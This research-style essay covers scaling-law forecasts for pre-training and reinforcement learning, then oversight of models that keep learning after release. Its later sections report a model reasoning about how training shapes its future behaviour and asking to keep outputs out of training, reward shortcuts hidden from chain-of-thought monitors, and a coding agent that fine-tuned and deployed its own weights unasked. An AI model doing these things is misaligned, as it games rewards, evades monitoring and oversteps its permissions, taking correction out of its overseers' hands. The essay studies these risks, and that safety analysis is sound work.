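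Test scores also depend on things that barely affect the loss. Microsoft's team notes that models learn to handle the multiple-choice format only at a surprisingly large scale, so a smaller model may get a question wrong even if it has learned the answer. One mathematics test requires the model to put its answer inside a particular formatting command. One programming test mixes two invisible characters to mark line endings, which affects some models.

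Loss also doesn't reflect how mistakes accumulate when a model writes its own answer and has to continue from its errors. When loss is measured, the model is given the correct text up to each position, so an early error can't spoil the rest. Microsoft prefers loss for daily decisions because it takes little compute to measure and is less sensitive to such details, but for the same reasons it can miss what users will experience. The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but very different capability scores. Microsoft's team calls finding early measurements that predict later performance a fundamental open challenge.

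### The S-curve of reinforcement learning

In RL, the usual score is the share of problems that the model solves, which is closer to an ability but can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted a curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the score at the start, C is the computing spent on RL, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing that brings half of the total gain, and B determines how steeply the score climbs around that point. (A and B have nothing to do with the constants in Hoffmann's law.)

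Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 2 and C_mid = 4,000 chip-hours. It reaches 40% after 4,000 chip-hours, 52% after 8,000, 57.6% after 16,000 and 59.4% after 32,000. The last doubling uses as much compute as all the training before it and adds less than two points.

The study used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Its main model had 8 billion weights and trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 updates, the model made 16 attempts at each of another 1,000 problems from the same collection. In the longest run, the team fitted curves to the results from the first 50,000 chip-hours, then continued training to 100,000. The score levelled off near 65%.

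| Curve | Chip-hours used for the fit | Predicted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 1,500 to 50,000 | 64.5% |
| S-curve | 5,000 to 50,000 | 64.5% |
| Power law, as in pre-training | 1,500 to 50,000 | 100% |
| Power law, as in pre-training | 5,000 to 50,000 | 74% |

The forecasting method also worked on Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout, where a curve fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours matched the results up to 45,000. The fitted ceilings of three repeated runs varied by at most 1.5 points either way, so the team treats a difference of less than two points as noise.

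The ceiling depends on the method as well as the model. In one test, calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it but slowed early progress, so a developer who compared settings after a short run would often pick the wrong one, a mistake the curve can help to avoid.

The law can't predict that a run will become unstable. The team's first recipe became unstable after about 3,500 chip-hours, when more than a tenth of the answers were hitting the length limit. Khatri and colleagues also state that the law holds for a fixed model and fixed training data, and they leave laws that include pre-training to future work. Their scores come from problems like those in training, and in runs with small batches, those scores kept rising while results on separate benchmarks stalled.

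### Larger models, longer runs and other subjects

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, had already looked for a law that covers different sizes of model. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family with RL on mathematics and fitted the share of problems that a model still gets wrong, L:

log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

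Here k is the speed of learning. With k = 0.1, ten times the computing would cut errors by about a fifth. The speed rises with the number of weights, N, but approaches a limit, K_max. A model with N₀ weights learns at half that limit.

A formula with constants fitted to models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights correctly predicted how fast the 72-billion-weight model would improve. By that size, adding more weights was already bringing smaller gains. With the same amount of compute, the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first because it could complete more updates. The formula also fitted Llama 3 models, but it describes progress only in mathematics. The same training brought marginal gains in programming and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

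Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) provide much weaker evidence in *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*. They trained small add-ons for four compressed models with 3 to 8 billion weights, on one chip, and fitted an S-curve with extra terms for model size and starting reward. The paper's summary puts the plateau at about 80% of a pass through the data, but its results put it at about 20%, which implies a very different stopping point. The fitted constants are also odd. For an 8-billion-weight model that ended with a reward of 20.8, the size term supplies 20 points and the S-curve at most 0.4. The formula therefore describes differences between models and captures little of how a run develops.

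Some developers predict scores with a straight line instead of an S-curve, assuming that the score rises by the same amount each time the computing doubles. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. Over the first 200 updates, the line and the S-curve fitted almost equally well. They then continued to 350 updates, nearly doubling the computing. The mathematics run stayed closer to the line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

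Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically, in a simplified model of RL, why both curves fit. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so a developer with data only from that part of a run can't tell whether a ceiling is close. Khatri's team probably succeeded because it used data from half of a very long run, in which the curve had already begun to bend.

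The forecasts in Cheng's study were accurate for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. Training on the same mathematics problems also changed the performance of a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. A law for one subject is therefore of little use for predicting a model's other abilities.

Microsoft reports straight-line progress over thousands of updates for MAI-Thinking-1, but that progress includes the effects of the restarts, longer answers and better base models along the way. Extrapolating the line therefore assumes that the engineers will keep finding improvements at the same pace.

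### Where the forecasts fail to connect

Even if both kinds of law are reliable, the pre-training law predicts only the base model's loss, while the RL curve requires a starting score and a ceiling. No formula in general use calculates these from the loss.

Nathan Lambert wrote on Interconnects in 2025 that a laboratory had to finish pre-training before it could apply post-training and see how good the model was. A new base model, as with the original GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 (also known as Orion), could need a lot of post-training to bring it under control. The model's final performance and the date it would be ready were both very hard to predict.

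A disappointing early version was also hard to interpret. The base model might be poor, or the team might not yet have found the right way to post-train it.

Lambert expected longer RL runs to shorten the wait for results, because a developer can finish and test checkpoints while a run is still going. Results arrive in smaller, more frequent steps. This removes part of the forecasting problem without merging the stages, because more of the training now takes place after pretraining.

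Another way around the gap is to test the model just before RL. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with better coverage before RL generally had better coverage after it. In the puzzle experiment by Song and colleagues, however, the staged model started with the better score but finished with the worse one. The results probably differ because of what each team compared. Most of Bansal's checkpoints came from different points in the same kind of pre-training, so a higher score mainly meant that the model had learned more. Song's models had been trained on the worked solutions in different ways, and concentrated training just before a test can raise a score without making later learning easier.

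A starting score is therefore a reasonable guide when the recipe stays the same, but a poor one for choosing between recipes. The favourable result also leaves out the failed early runs, so the score predicts how well a successful run will end, but not whether a run will succeed.

The closest thing to a law connecting pre-training to RL comes from chess. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model's pre-training loss predicts its performance after RL, and that diminishing returns in pre-training therefore lead to diminishing returns in performance after RL. Chess suits such a study because a program can check every move, but it is a narrow subject. A language model can lower its loss by learning more French, which will do little for its algebra, whereas a chess model can lower its loss mainly by getting better at predicting chess.

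### How merging could help

In unified training, the whole recipe becomes a record of how much each source contributed at each step, and the same loss applies throughout. Researchers could make that record an input to the law instead of fitting separate laws and trying to connect them. The simplest version would extend Hoffmann's formula to several sources. For the loss in subject j, it might be

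Lⱼ = Eⱼ + Aⱼ/Nᵃ + Bⱼ/(Σₛ wⱼₛ · Dₛ)ᵇ

Dₛ is the number of tokens from source s, and wⱼₛ is how much each of them contributes to learning subject j. A token from an algebra textbook might count fully towards algebra, a tenth towards physics and not at all towards French. This is only a sketch, but with a single record, a developer could ask what would happen if it moved a billion tokens of worked solutions from one part of the mixture to another, or used the same amount of computing for rollouts. Under staged training, answering that question requires combining two or three separate scaling laws.

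A merged run could also give earlier evidence about the finished model. If the mixture includes instructions and practice problems from the start, even an early checkpoint can attempt the tasks that users care about. The developer could then track scores on those tasks directly and rely less on inferring them from loss. This would largely avoid the situation Lambert described, in which a developer has a finished base model but no good idea of what it will become.

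### How merging could make forecasts worse

The values of w are the weak point of any such law. Five sources and five subjects require 25 values, which would all have to stay constant as the model grows, but the value for Microsoft's duplicated science text fell with scale. Small changes in the mixture can also matter a good deal. In Cheng's study, the 5,000 programming problems made up less than a tenth of the training set, yet the run with them levelled off while the run without them kept climbing. Coverage on a programming test also moved in opposite directions in the two runs. Some of this may be chance, since there was only one run of each kind, but a law for mixtures would have to explain it.

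The order of the data also matters, but the formula above uses only totals, so it gives the same prediction whether worked solutions come first, last or throughout. Song's coding results changed when the text stopped halfway through training, even though the average share of text stayed the same. A realistic law would have to include the full schedule, and there are far more possible schedules than anyone can test.

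Self-generated data cause a deeper problem. Hoffmann's D is known before training begins, but during RL the model generates its own examples. Their quality depends on how good the model has become, which is what the law is supposed to predict. The loss on these examples also stops being a useful measure, because a model that always writes the same solution will have a very low loss on its own correct answers whether it solves many problems or only a few. Researchers would have to predict scores on outside tests instead, and those forecasts have been less reliable.

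Models that keep learning after release would lack the fixed quantities that forecasts still rely on, such as a final number of tokens or amount of computing. Khatri's ceiling also depends on the training problems staying the same, but users bring new ones, and the model's own work may change what they ask for next. A developer could still use recent months to forecast the next one, but could not forecast a final level of performance because there would be none.

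A merged run with a planned end therefore looks predictable in principle, and removing the join between stages would fix the worst gap in today's forecasts. For the next few years, though, merging would more likely make forecasts worse, because most of the uncertainty comes from RL, and staged training keeps that uncertainty out of pre-training, where scaling laws work best. In Song's comparison of computing budgets, the best method changed twice as the budget grew, so a developer who had extrapolated from the smaller budgets could easily have chosen the wrong one.

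### Measurements that would settle it

The most direct test would compare forecasts for the two methods. Researchers could train models of five sizes on four schedules, one of them staged, using the same sources and total compute. With three random seeds for each combination, this would take 60 runs, about as many as Tan's team trained. The researchers would fit a scaling law to the four smaller sizes and publish predictions for the largest before training it. The better method for forecasting would be the one with the smaller prediction error relative to the spread between seeds.

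The predictions should cover subjects outside the RL problems, because that is where Cheng's forecasts were least reliable. They should also include failed runs, since a law that works only after researchers remove the failures would be of little use to a developer who can afford only one large run. The team should also predict the result of a schedule it did not use to fit the law. An accurate prediction would show that the law describes something about mixing in general, while a failure would mean that developers need a new set of experiments every time they change the recipe.

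A smaller experiment could show whether the chess result extends to language. It needs pairs of base models that have the same loss but were trained on different text, and every model then goes through the same RL. If the two models in each pair finish with similar scores, loss is enough to predict the result of RL, and the main forecasting argument for merging the stages becomes much weaker. If their scores differ widely, a law for predicting those scores would need further measurements of the base model, such as its coverage in each subject.

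The developer of a model that keeps learning after release could publish monthly forecasts of the model's performance one month and six months ahead. The forecasts would cover a fixed set of tasks and a set drawn from users' new work. If the six-month forecasts for new work were not much less accurate than the one-month forecasts, the model could still be predictable enough to plan around, even without a final version.

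## Oversight when training has no clear stages

Developers and outside evaluators test a language model once its weights have stopped changing. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. The test results depend on the freeze. When a government institute tests a model and writes a report, the report is useful because the public gets the same model. If the model learned from its users, they would soon be using versions that nobody had tested.

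Merging the stages before release disrupts this arrangement much less, because a unified run like Song's still ends with weights that a developer can freeze and an institute can test. But evaluators lose the base model, which they compare with the finished one to find out what post-training changed. Yue and colleagues, for example, could argue that RL had narrowed a model only because they had the same model without RL.

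Merging the stages also removes a convenient point for corrections. In staged training, if a test shows that a model gives dangerous advice, developers can go back to the checkpoint before SFT, add examples and train again, which takes far less compute than repeating pre-training. They could add a short correction to the end of a merged run, but that would be a separate stage again.

Tests of the finished model can still miss what happened during training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model that sometimes reasons, unprompted, that training might make a bad action more likely later. In the paper's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed matched the developer's intentions. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended, so Højmark and Newman want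 evaluators to look for this reasoning throughout training. OpenAI has seen similar reasoning during RL in an internal model, which sometimes asked for its outputs to be left out of training.

### Where legal duties begin

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that it will. It then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also put a model trained with fewer calculations in this category because of the model's abilities or reach.

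The count covers pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning together, so merging them doesn't change the total. But the Act's introductory notes describe the count as covering work done before deployment, so it is unclear how to treat a model that passes 10²⁵ a year after its release. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of the main pre-training run, including updates after release, as part of the life of one model. A model that kept learning for ten years could therefore legally remain the same model, even if it had changed almost completely.

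Under a separate rule in the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the company cannot find out that figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead. The rule does not apply to a developer updating its own model, so it is not a general test of when a model becomes new.

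The EU's code of practice, also from July 2025, suits gradual change better. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories assess risk throughout a model's life and run lighter tests at trigger points they define, such as a date, an amount of computing or wider access for users. They carry out a full assessment before release, and another when a change materially undermines their earlier reasons for accepting the risk. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the assessment before users get the new version. They must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

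California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and explicitly counts those used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer has to publish a report when it releases a new model above the threshold, or a "substantially modified" version of one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a safety framework. The framework has to explain how they decide that a modification is substantial, so large developers more or less decide for themselves when a gradually changing model needs a new report. The threshold may also leave out many strong models, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 reportedly took fewer calculations to train.

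### What the companies' own frameworks cover

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes pre-release tests in line with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version then in force, Anthropic would fully assess any model notably more capable than the last one it had assessed, meaning one with either four times the effective compute (a measure that also counts gains from more efficient methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic has since added a public roadmap of its highest-priority safety goals. When Cheng (2026) looked at the roadmap in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, it had no goal for alignment.

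OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models, significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets safeguards for three settings: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and added protection against misuse at scale during external deployment. A model that learned from its customers would be in research and external deployment at the same time, and a model is hard to keep in a sandbox while the public uses it.

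In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates the second version to February 2025 and the third to September. Under the third version, further assessments of a released model depend on whether it has meaningful new abilities or a material improvement in performance.

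These assessments are too large for any company to repeat every week. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and concerns only one named release. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and outside testers worked on several of these.

### A model that changes every week

Suppose a developer releases a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, and then keeps training it on its users' work and replaces the weights every week. Each update uses 1% as much computing as the original training, which would cost around $1.6 million on the assumptions that Denain and Wu used. After n weeks, the total is

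C(n) = 8 × 10²⁵ + n · 8 × 10²³

The rules would apply as follows.

| Rule | Trigger | When it applies to the weekly model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Total above 10²⁵ | Before release, and no second time |
| EU one-third rule | Another company's changes exceed a third of the original computing | Never for the developer. Week 34 for an outside company making the same updates, if they count together |
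| EU code of practice | A change that undermines the earlier assessment, or six months for the most capable models | Before any update that changes the risk materially, otherwise around week 26 |
| California's SB 53 | Total above 10²⁶, then each substantial modification | The total passes 10²⁶ in week 26. After that it depends on the developer's definition |
| Anthropic, 2025 version | Fourfold effective computing, or six months of improvements | Around week 26 |
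| OpenAI, 2025 version | An unexpectedly large gain in ability | No fixed week |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 version | Sixfold effective computing, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Around week 13 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | Meaningful new abilities or a material improvement | No fixed week |

The computing rules would rarely trigger an assessment of this model. Without more efficient methods, it would need 300 weekly updates to reach Anthropic's fourfold increase and 500 to reach Google's sixfold one. The calendar rules apply however a model is trained, but a model could change a good deal in 26 weeks. Rules based on ability could trigger an assessment in any week, so the developer would need to run some quick tests on every update to decide whether a full assessment is due.

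Under SB 53, the developer owed no report at release because the model was below the threshold. In week 26 an ordinary update takes it over the threshold, and the law is unclear on whether that update counts as releasing a new frontier model. A regulator could reasonably say that it does. The developer could reply, probably correctly, that nothing important had changed since week 25.

### Tracing a behaviour to its cause

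When a test reveals a fault, the developer has to find the cause. Researchers have recently studied this for one property, the readability of a model's chain of thought. Developers use other language models to read that reasoning and look for signs of misconduct. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties this oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

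In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI studied how different parts of training affect monitorability. They used two indirect measures. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, since a model that can do this can keep more of its reasoning from a monitor. The second is controllability, which is how well the model can change what its written reasoning shows when asked to.

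The two measures responded to different parts of training. Unwritten reasoning got better with lower base-model perplexity and with some changes to the network's design. Perplexity is another way of expressing the next-token loss:

Perplexity = e^Loss

A loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7.0, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Controllability could rise with RL and with training on model-generated data. Wang and colleagues expect both trends to make future models harder to monitor, although they call the two measures imperfect.

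In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2026, draganover collects further evidence that better base models can do more without written reasoning, and asks all the leading laboratories to publish this relationship for their own models. The correlation is plausible, because a model that predicts text better has probably learned to do more of the necessary work inside the network before it writes anything. If so, keeping pre-training separate would not protect the readability of a model's reasoning, because ordinary progress in pre-training is one of the things that reduces it. A developer could also watch for this problem in a merged run by measuring the loss on a fixed set of documents at any point.

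The evidence on RL is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability rises with model size but falls quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that RL can raise controllability. Both results may be right, because "post-training" and "RL" cover many different tasks and rewards. The behavior being rewarded seems more informative than the training stage.

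Google's experience supports this. Its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut means getting the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. The run was not part of any released model.

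During the run, words connected with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. At the start, the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them, and by the end this had risen to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions reflect the true number of shortcuts, then silent ones became about four times as common:

1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

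From the model's reasoning alone, the run would have seemed to be going well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Google identified the cause by comparing two runs that differed in one respect, rather than comparing a model before and after a stage. In the second run, the penalty was computed without the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. A developer could make the same kind of comparison with merged training, as Song and colleagues did when they removed the main sources of code from their mixture.

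This takes a lot of computing for a large model. With five sources of data, removing each in turn takes five extra runs, and testing every combination takes 32. A developer could avoid most of this computing by branching from a late checkpoint and training each version for a short time, but this would miss any effect that takes longer to appear. With staged training, a developer can get a rough answer with almost no extra computing, because the checkpoints from before and after each stage already exist.

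OpenAI had a similar accident on a larger scale when it graded the chain of thought in some RL runs for released models. It found no clear loss of readability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is partly about scale. The mistake affected only a tiny share of the training, but outsiders don't know how large these runs are, and a tiny share of a very large run may still be more than the amounts that have damaged readability in experiments.

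Readability can also decline when no one grades the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as one cause. Another cause is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can also change the reasoning.

This is a reason to be careful with methods that introduce reasoning before post-training. Tian and colleagues rewarded shorter chains of thought, and the Nvidia method would reward a chain that no person could follow, as long as it improved the prediction. A developer who used such methods would need to start testing the readability of the model's reasoning before post-training.

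### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers can currently use the final part of training to correct the results of earlier training. A 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, asks what would happen if a model kept learning after that. Its third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, argues that safety training would lose its "last-mover advantage", because the last influence on the model would be users' tasks, which nobody chooses with safety in mind.

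Experiments by Seawell's and Qi's teams have shown that later training can undo what a model learned earlier. Qi's result also shows that doing safety training last was never a strong protection, at least against someone who could train the model further. If models kept learning after release, users in general would have something like that power, and most would not know they were using it.

The post describes three ways in which a model's values could change in use. The most straightforward is that the work itself rewards bad habits. The post gives examples from human jobs, where people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time and people who sell things can become more manipulative. One experiment trained a learning agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI, a task unlikely to teach honesty.

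The Oxford piece gives a more ordinary example, a coding assistant that sometimes refuses requests about security. Some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies its users, it will learn that people who object to a refusal usually deserve an answer, and it will gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it or given it a bad instruction. The assistant might also learn a lot about breaking into software from legitimate conversations, which would make the original test of its abilities out of date.

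The post's second concern is that an agent might think about its own goals and reorganise them around a simpler principle, as some people move from common-sense morality to utilitarianism. This could begin when two goals conflict, or when the agent faces a situation that its instructions don't cover. A learning agent could keep its conclusions and act on them for months, whereas today a model's conclusions disappear at the end of the conversation unless someone saves them. The argument is by analogy with people, and the post acknowledges that several other researchers disagree with its view of how likely such reflection is.

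Values could also spread between copies of a model that share memories or weight updates. A copy whose values favor influencing its successors would have more reason than other copies to write things into the shared memory. Those values might then become more common over time, even if they were rare at first.

All of these risks are worse if updates have no limit and nobody can read them. Updates stored as text are easier to check and delete than changes to weights, but an agent could copy its written memories to another system much more easily than it could steal weights. The writers still prefer text overall.

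They also expect two existing safeguards to become less useful. Some developers filter dangerous information out of the pre-training data, but a learning agent could pick up the same information while working, perhaps from someone who supplies it one harmless-looking piece at a time. Tests before release would also be less realistic, because the behaviour of an agent with months of memories may depend on long chains of events that a tester can't easily reproduce.

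The argument about rewards at work is the most convincing of these because it assumes only what RL already does. The arguments about reflection and spreading values depend on agents having long, persistent memories, and there is little direct evidence about how such agents behave. According to the Oxford piece, continual learning is unlikely to arrive soon in the most advanced models. That leaves some time to prepare, although start-ups are already raising money to develop continual learning.

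### What merged training could make easier

Safety training can work without coming last. A developer who mixes the stages can include examples of good conduct throughout training. Sam and colleagues' results suggest that starting early helps the model retain what it learns from such examples during later fine-tuning. A mixture would also keep repeating the examples, as Song's mixture repeated general text. It is less certain that this would prevent a model from forgetting values, because Song's team measured only prediction loss and test scores, and OpenAI's stories of good AI conduct had little effect on agents.

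Learning after release need not remove safety training either. The LessWrong post suggests giving a model a small amount of character training every day before it goes back to its users. The developer's training would then come last again, after each day's learning. This would work best if the model learned only a little each day, because a brief correction can't be expected to reverse a large change.

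Merged training could also leave a better record. If the developer stored the mixture schedule and every example in training order, including the model's own answers and their scores, an investigator could search one log for the origin of a strange belief instead of asking four teams for their data. Storage is a minor obstacle. With a vocabulary of 200,019, each token takes 18 bits, so 30 trillion tokens take about 68 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives.

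Privacy would be a much bigger obstacle for a model that learns from customers, because the log would contain their documents and conversations, and some customers would insist that the developer delete them. If the developer found a suspicious example in the log, it would still have to train a version of the model without that example to check whether it caused the behaviour.

The other possible advantage is smaller steps between versions. If a developer releases a new model every six months and one starts giving bad medical advice, the developer has to search through six months of changes to find the cause. With weekly updates, it has only one week of changes to search and can restore last week's weights while it looks.

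Small changes are harder to notice, though. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, and the rate falls by 0.2 points a week. A developer tests each version on 1,000 new requests. The random error in each test is about 0.4 points, too large to reliably detect the weekly change. After 26 weeks the rate is 92.8%. Comparing each version only with the one before it would probably never reveal this decline, but a comparison with the original version would show it clearly.

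### Tests for a model that keeps changing

Most proposed remedies replace the missing stage boundary with another trigger for a full assessment. The assessment could begin when quick tests show that the model's abilities or refusals have changed by more than a set amount. It could also happen on a schedule, with outside evaluators examining a frozen checkpoint every few months. The EU's code of practice already uses both ideas. They work best together, because a developer's quick tests can miss a change, and scheduled assessments limit how long it can go unnoticed.

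The Oxford piece proposes drift bounds, which are limits on how far the model may move from the version that evaluators tested. The way of measuring that distance matters a good deal. If each update moves the weights by a distance d, then after n updates

Distance = n · d, if every update goes in the same direction

Distance ≈ √n · d, if the directions are unrelated

If each weekly update moves a model by a distance d, after a year a model that drifts steadily in one direction has moved 52d, while one that wanders randomly has moved about 7d. With a limit of 10d from the tested version, the steady drift would trigger an assessment in week 11, while the random wandering would not reach the limit for almost two years. A limit only on the size of each update would treat the two models identically.

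Distance between weights is still a crude measure, because a small change in some directions can remove a model's safeguards. Developers could instead keep a fixed set of prompts and measure the KL divergence between the tested version's answers and the current version's. This measures changes in behaviour directly, but only on those prompts. The model must also never learn from these prompts or from an outside evaluator's questions, since it might get better at passing the tests without getting any safer. Developers would need a reliable way to turn learning off during tests and to make sure that the model behaves the same when learning is off.

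Another proposal is to separate the parts of a model that learn from the parts that hold its safety training, perhaps using the sparse memory that Lin and colleagues built. The rest of the network would stay frozen, but the model's behaviour might still change. A refusal depends on the inputs the frozen weights receive as well as on the weights themselves, and new memories could change those inputs.

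Researchers might eventually inspect a model's internal features instead of testing its answers. If they knew which features produce a refusal, they could check after every update that those features were still there. The Oxford piece gives the hypothetical example of checking 50 such features, which would be far quicker than testing thousands of prompts and might reveal a problem before it affected behaviour. Current methods mostly describe a model that isn't changing, and researchers don't yet have good tools for following a feature through a million updates.

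Some more immediate options exist for models whose reasoning is readable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides successful monitoring into a chain of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor recognises the harm. Developers would report an indicator for each condition. When several indicators get worse together, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. The indicators could be measured on any checkpoint, so they don't depend on training stages.

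Developers may also be able to repair readability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra post-training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer. The general quantity behind this is mutual information:

I = E[log p(answer | prompt, reasoning) − log p(answer | prompt)]

If the reasoning is irrelevant to what the model does, the two probabilities are equal and the result is zero. The Nvidia team's reward has nearly the same form, but uses the real next token in place of the model's own answer. The training uses no monitor, so the model gets no practice in deceiving one.

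Bakker and Anwar's team tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on synthetic documents. The reasoning became easier to read in all three. Unsafe answers also became easier to predict from the reasoning of undamaged models. These were test cases made for research, so a large model might respond differently after a long RL run. The method is another reason to keep a final stage, or to repeat that stage at intervals if the model never stops learning.

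All of these remedies depend on the developer knowing when an update takes place. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports experiments from September 2026 in which a coding agent had a routine software-maintenance task and access to the weights of the model that powered it. The agent fine-tuned that model and put the new version into service, although nobody had told it to train anything. Irregular also showed that training started by an agent can remove a model's refusals. Limits on updates will therefore need to be backed by ordinary security, with strict control over which people and systems can change the weights.
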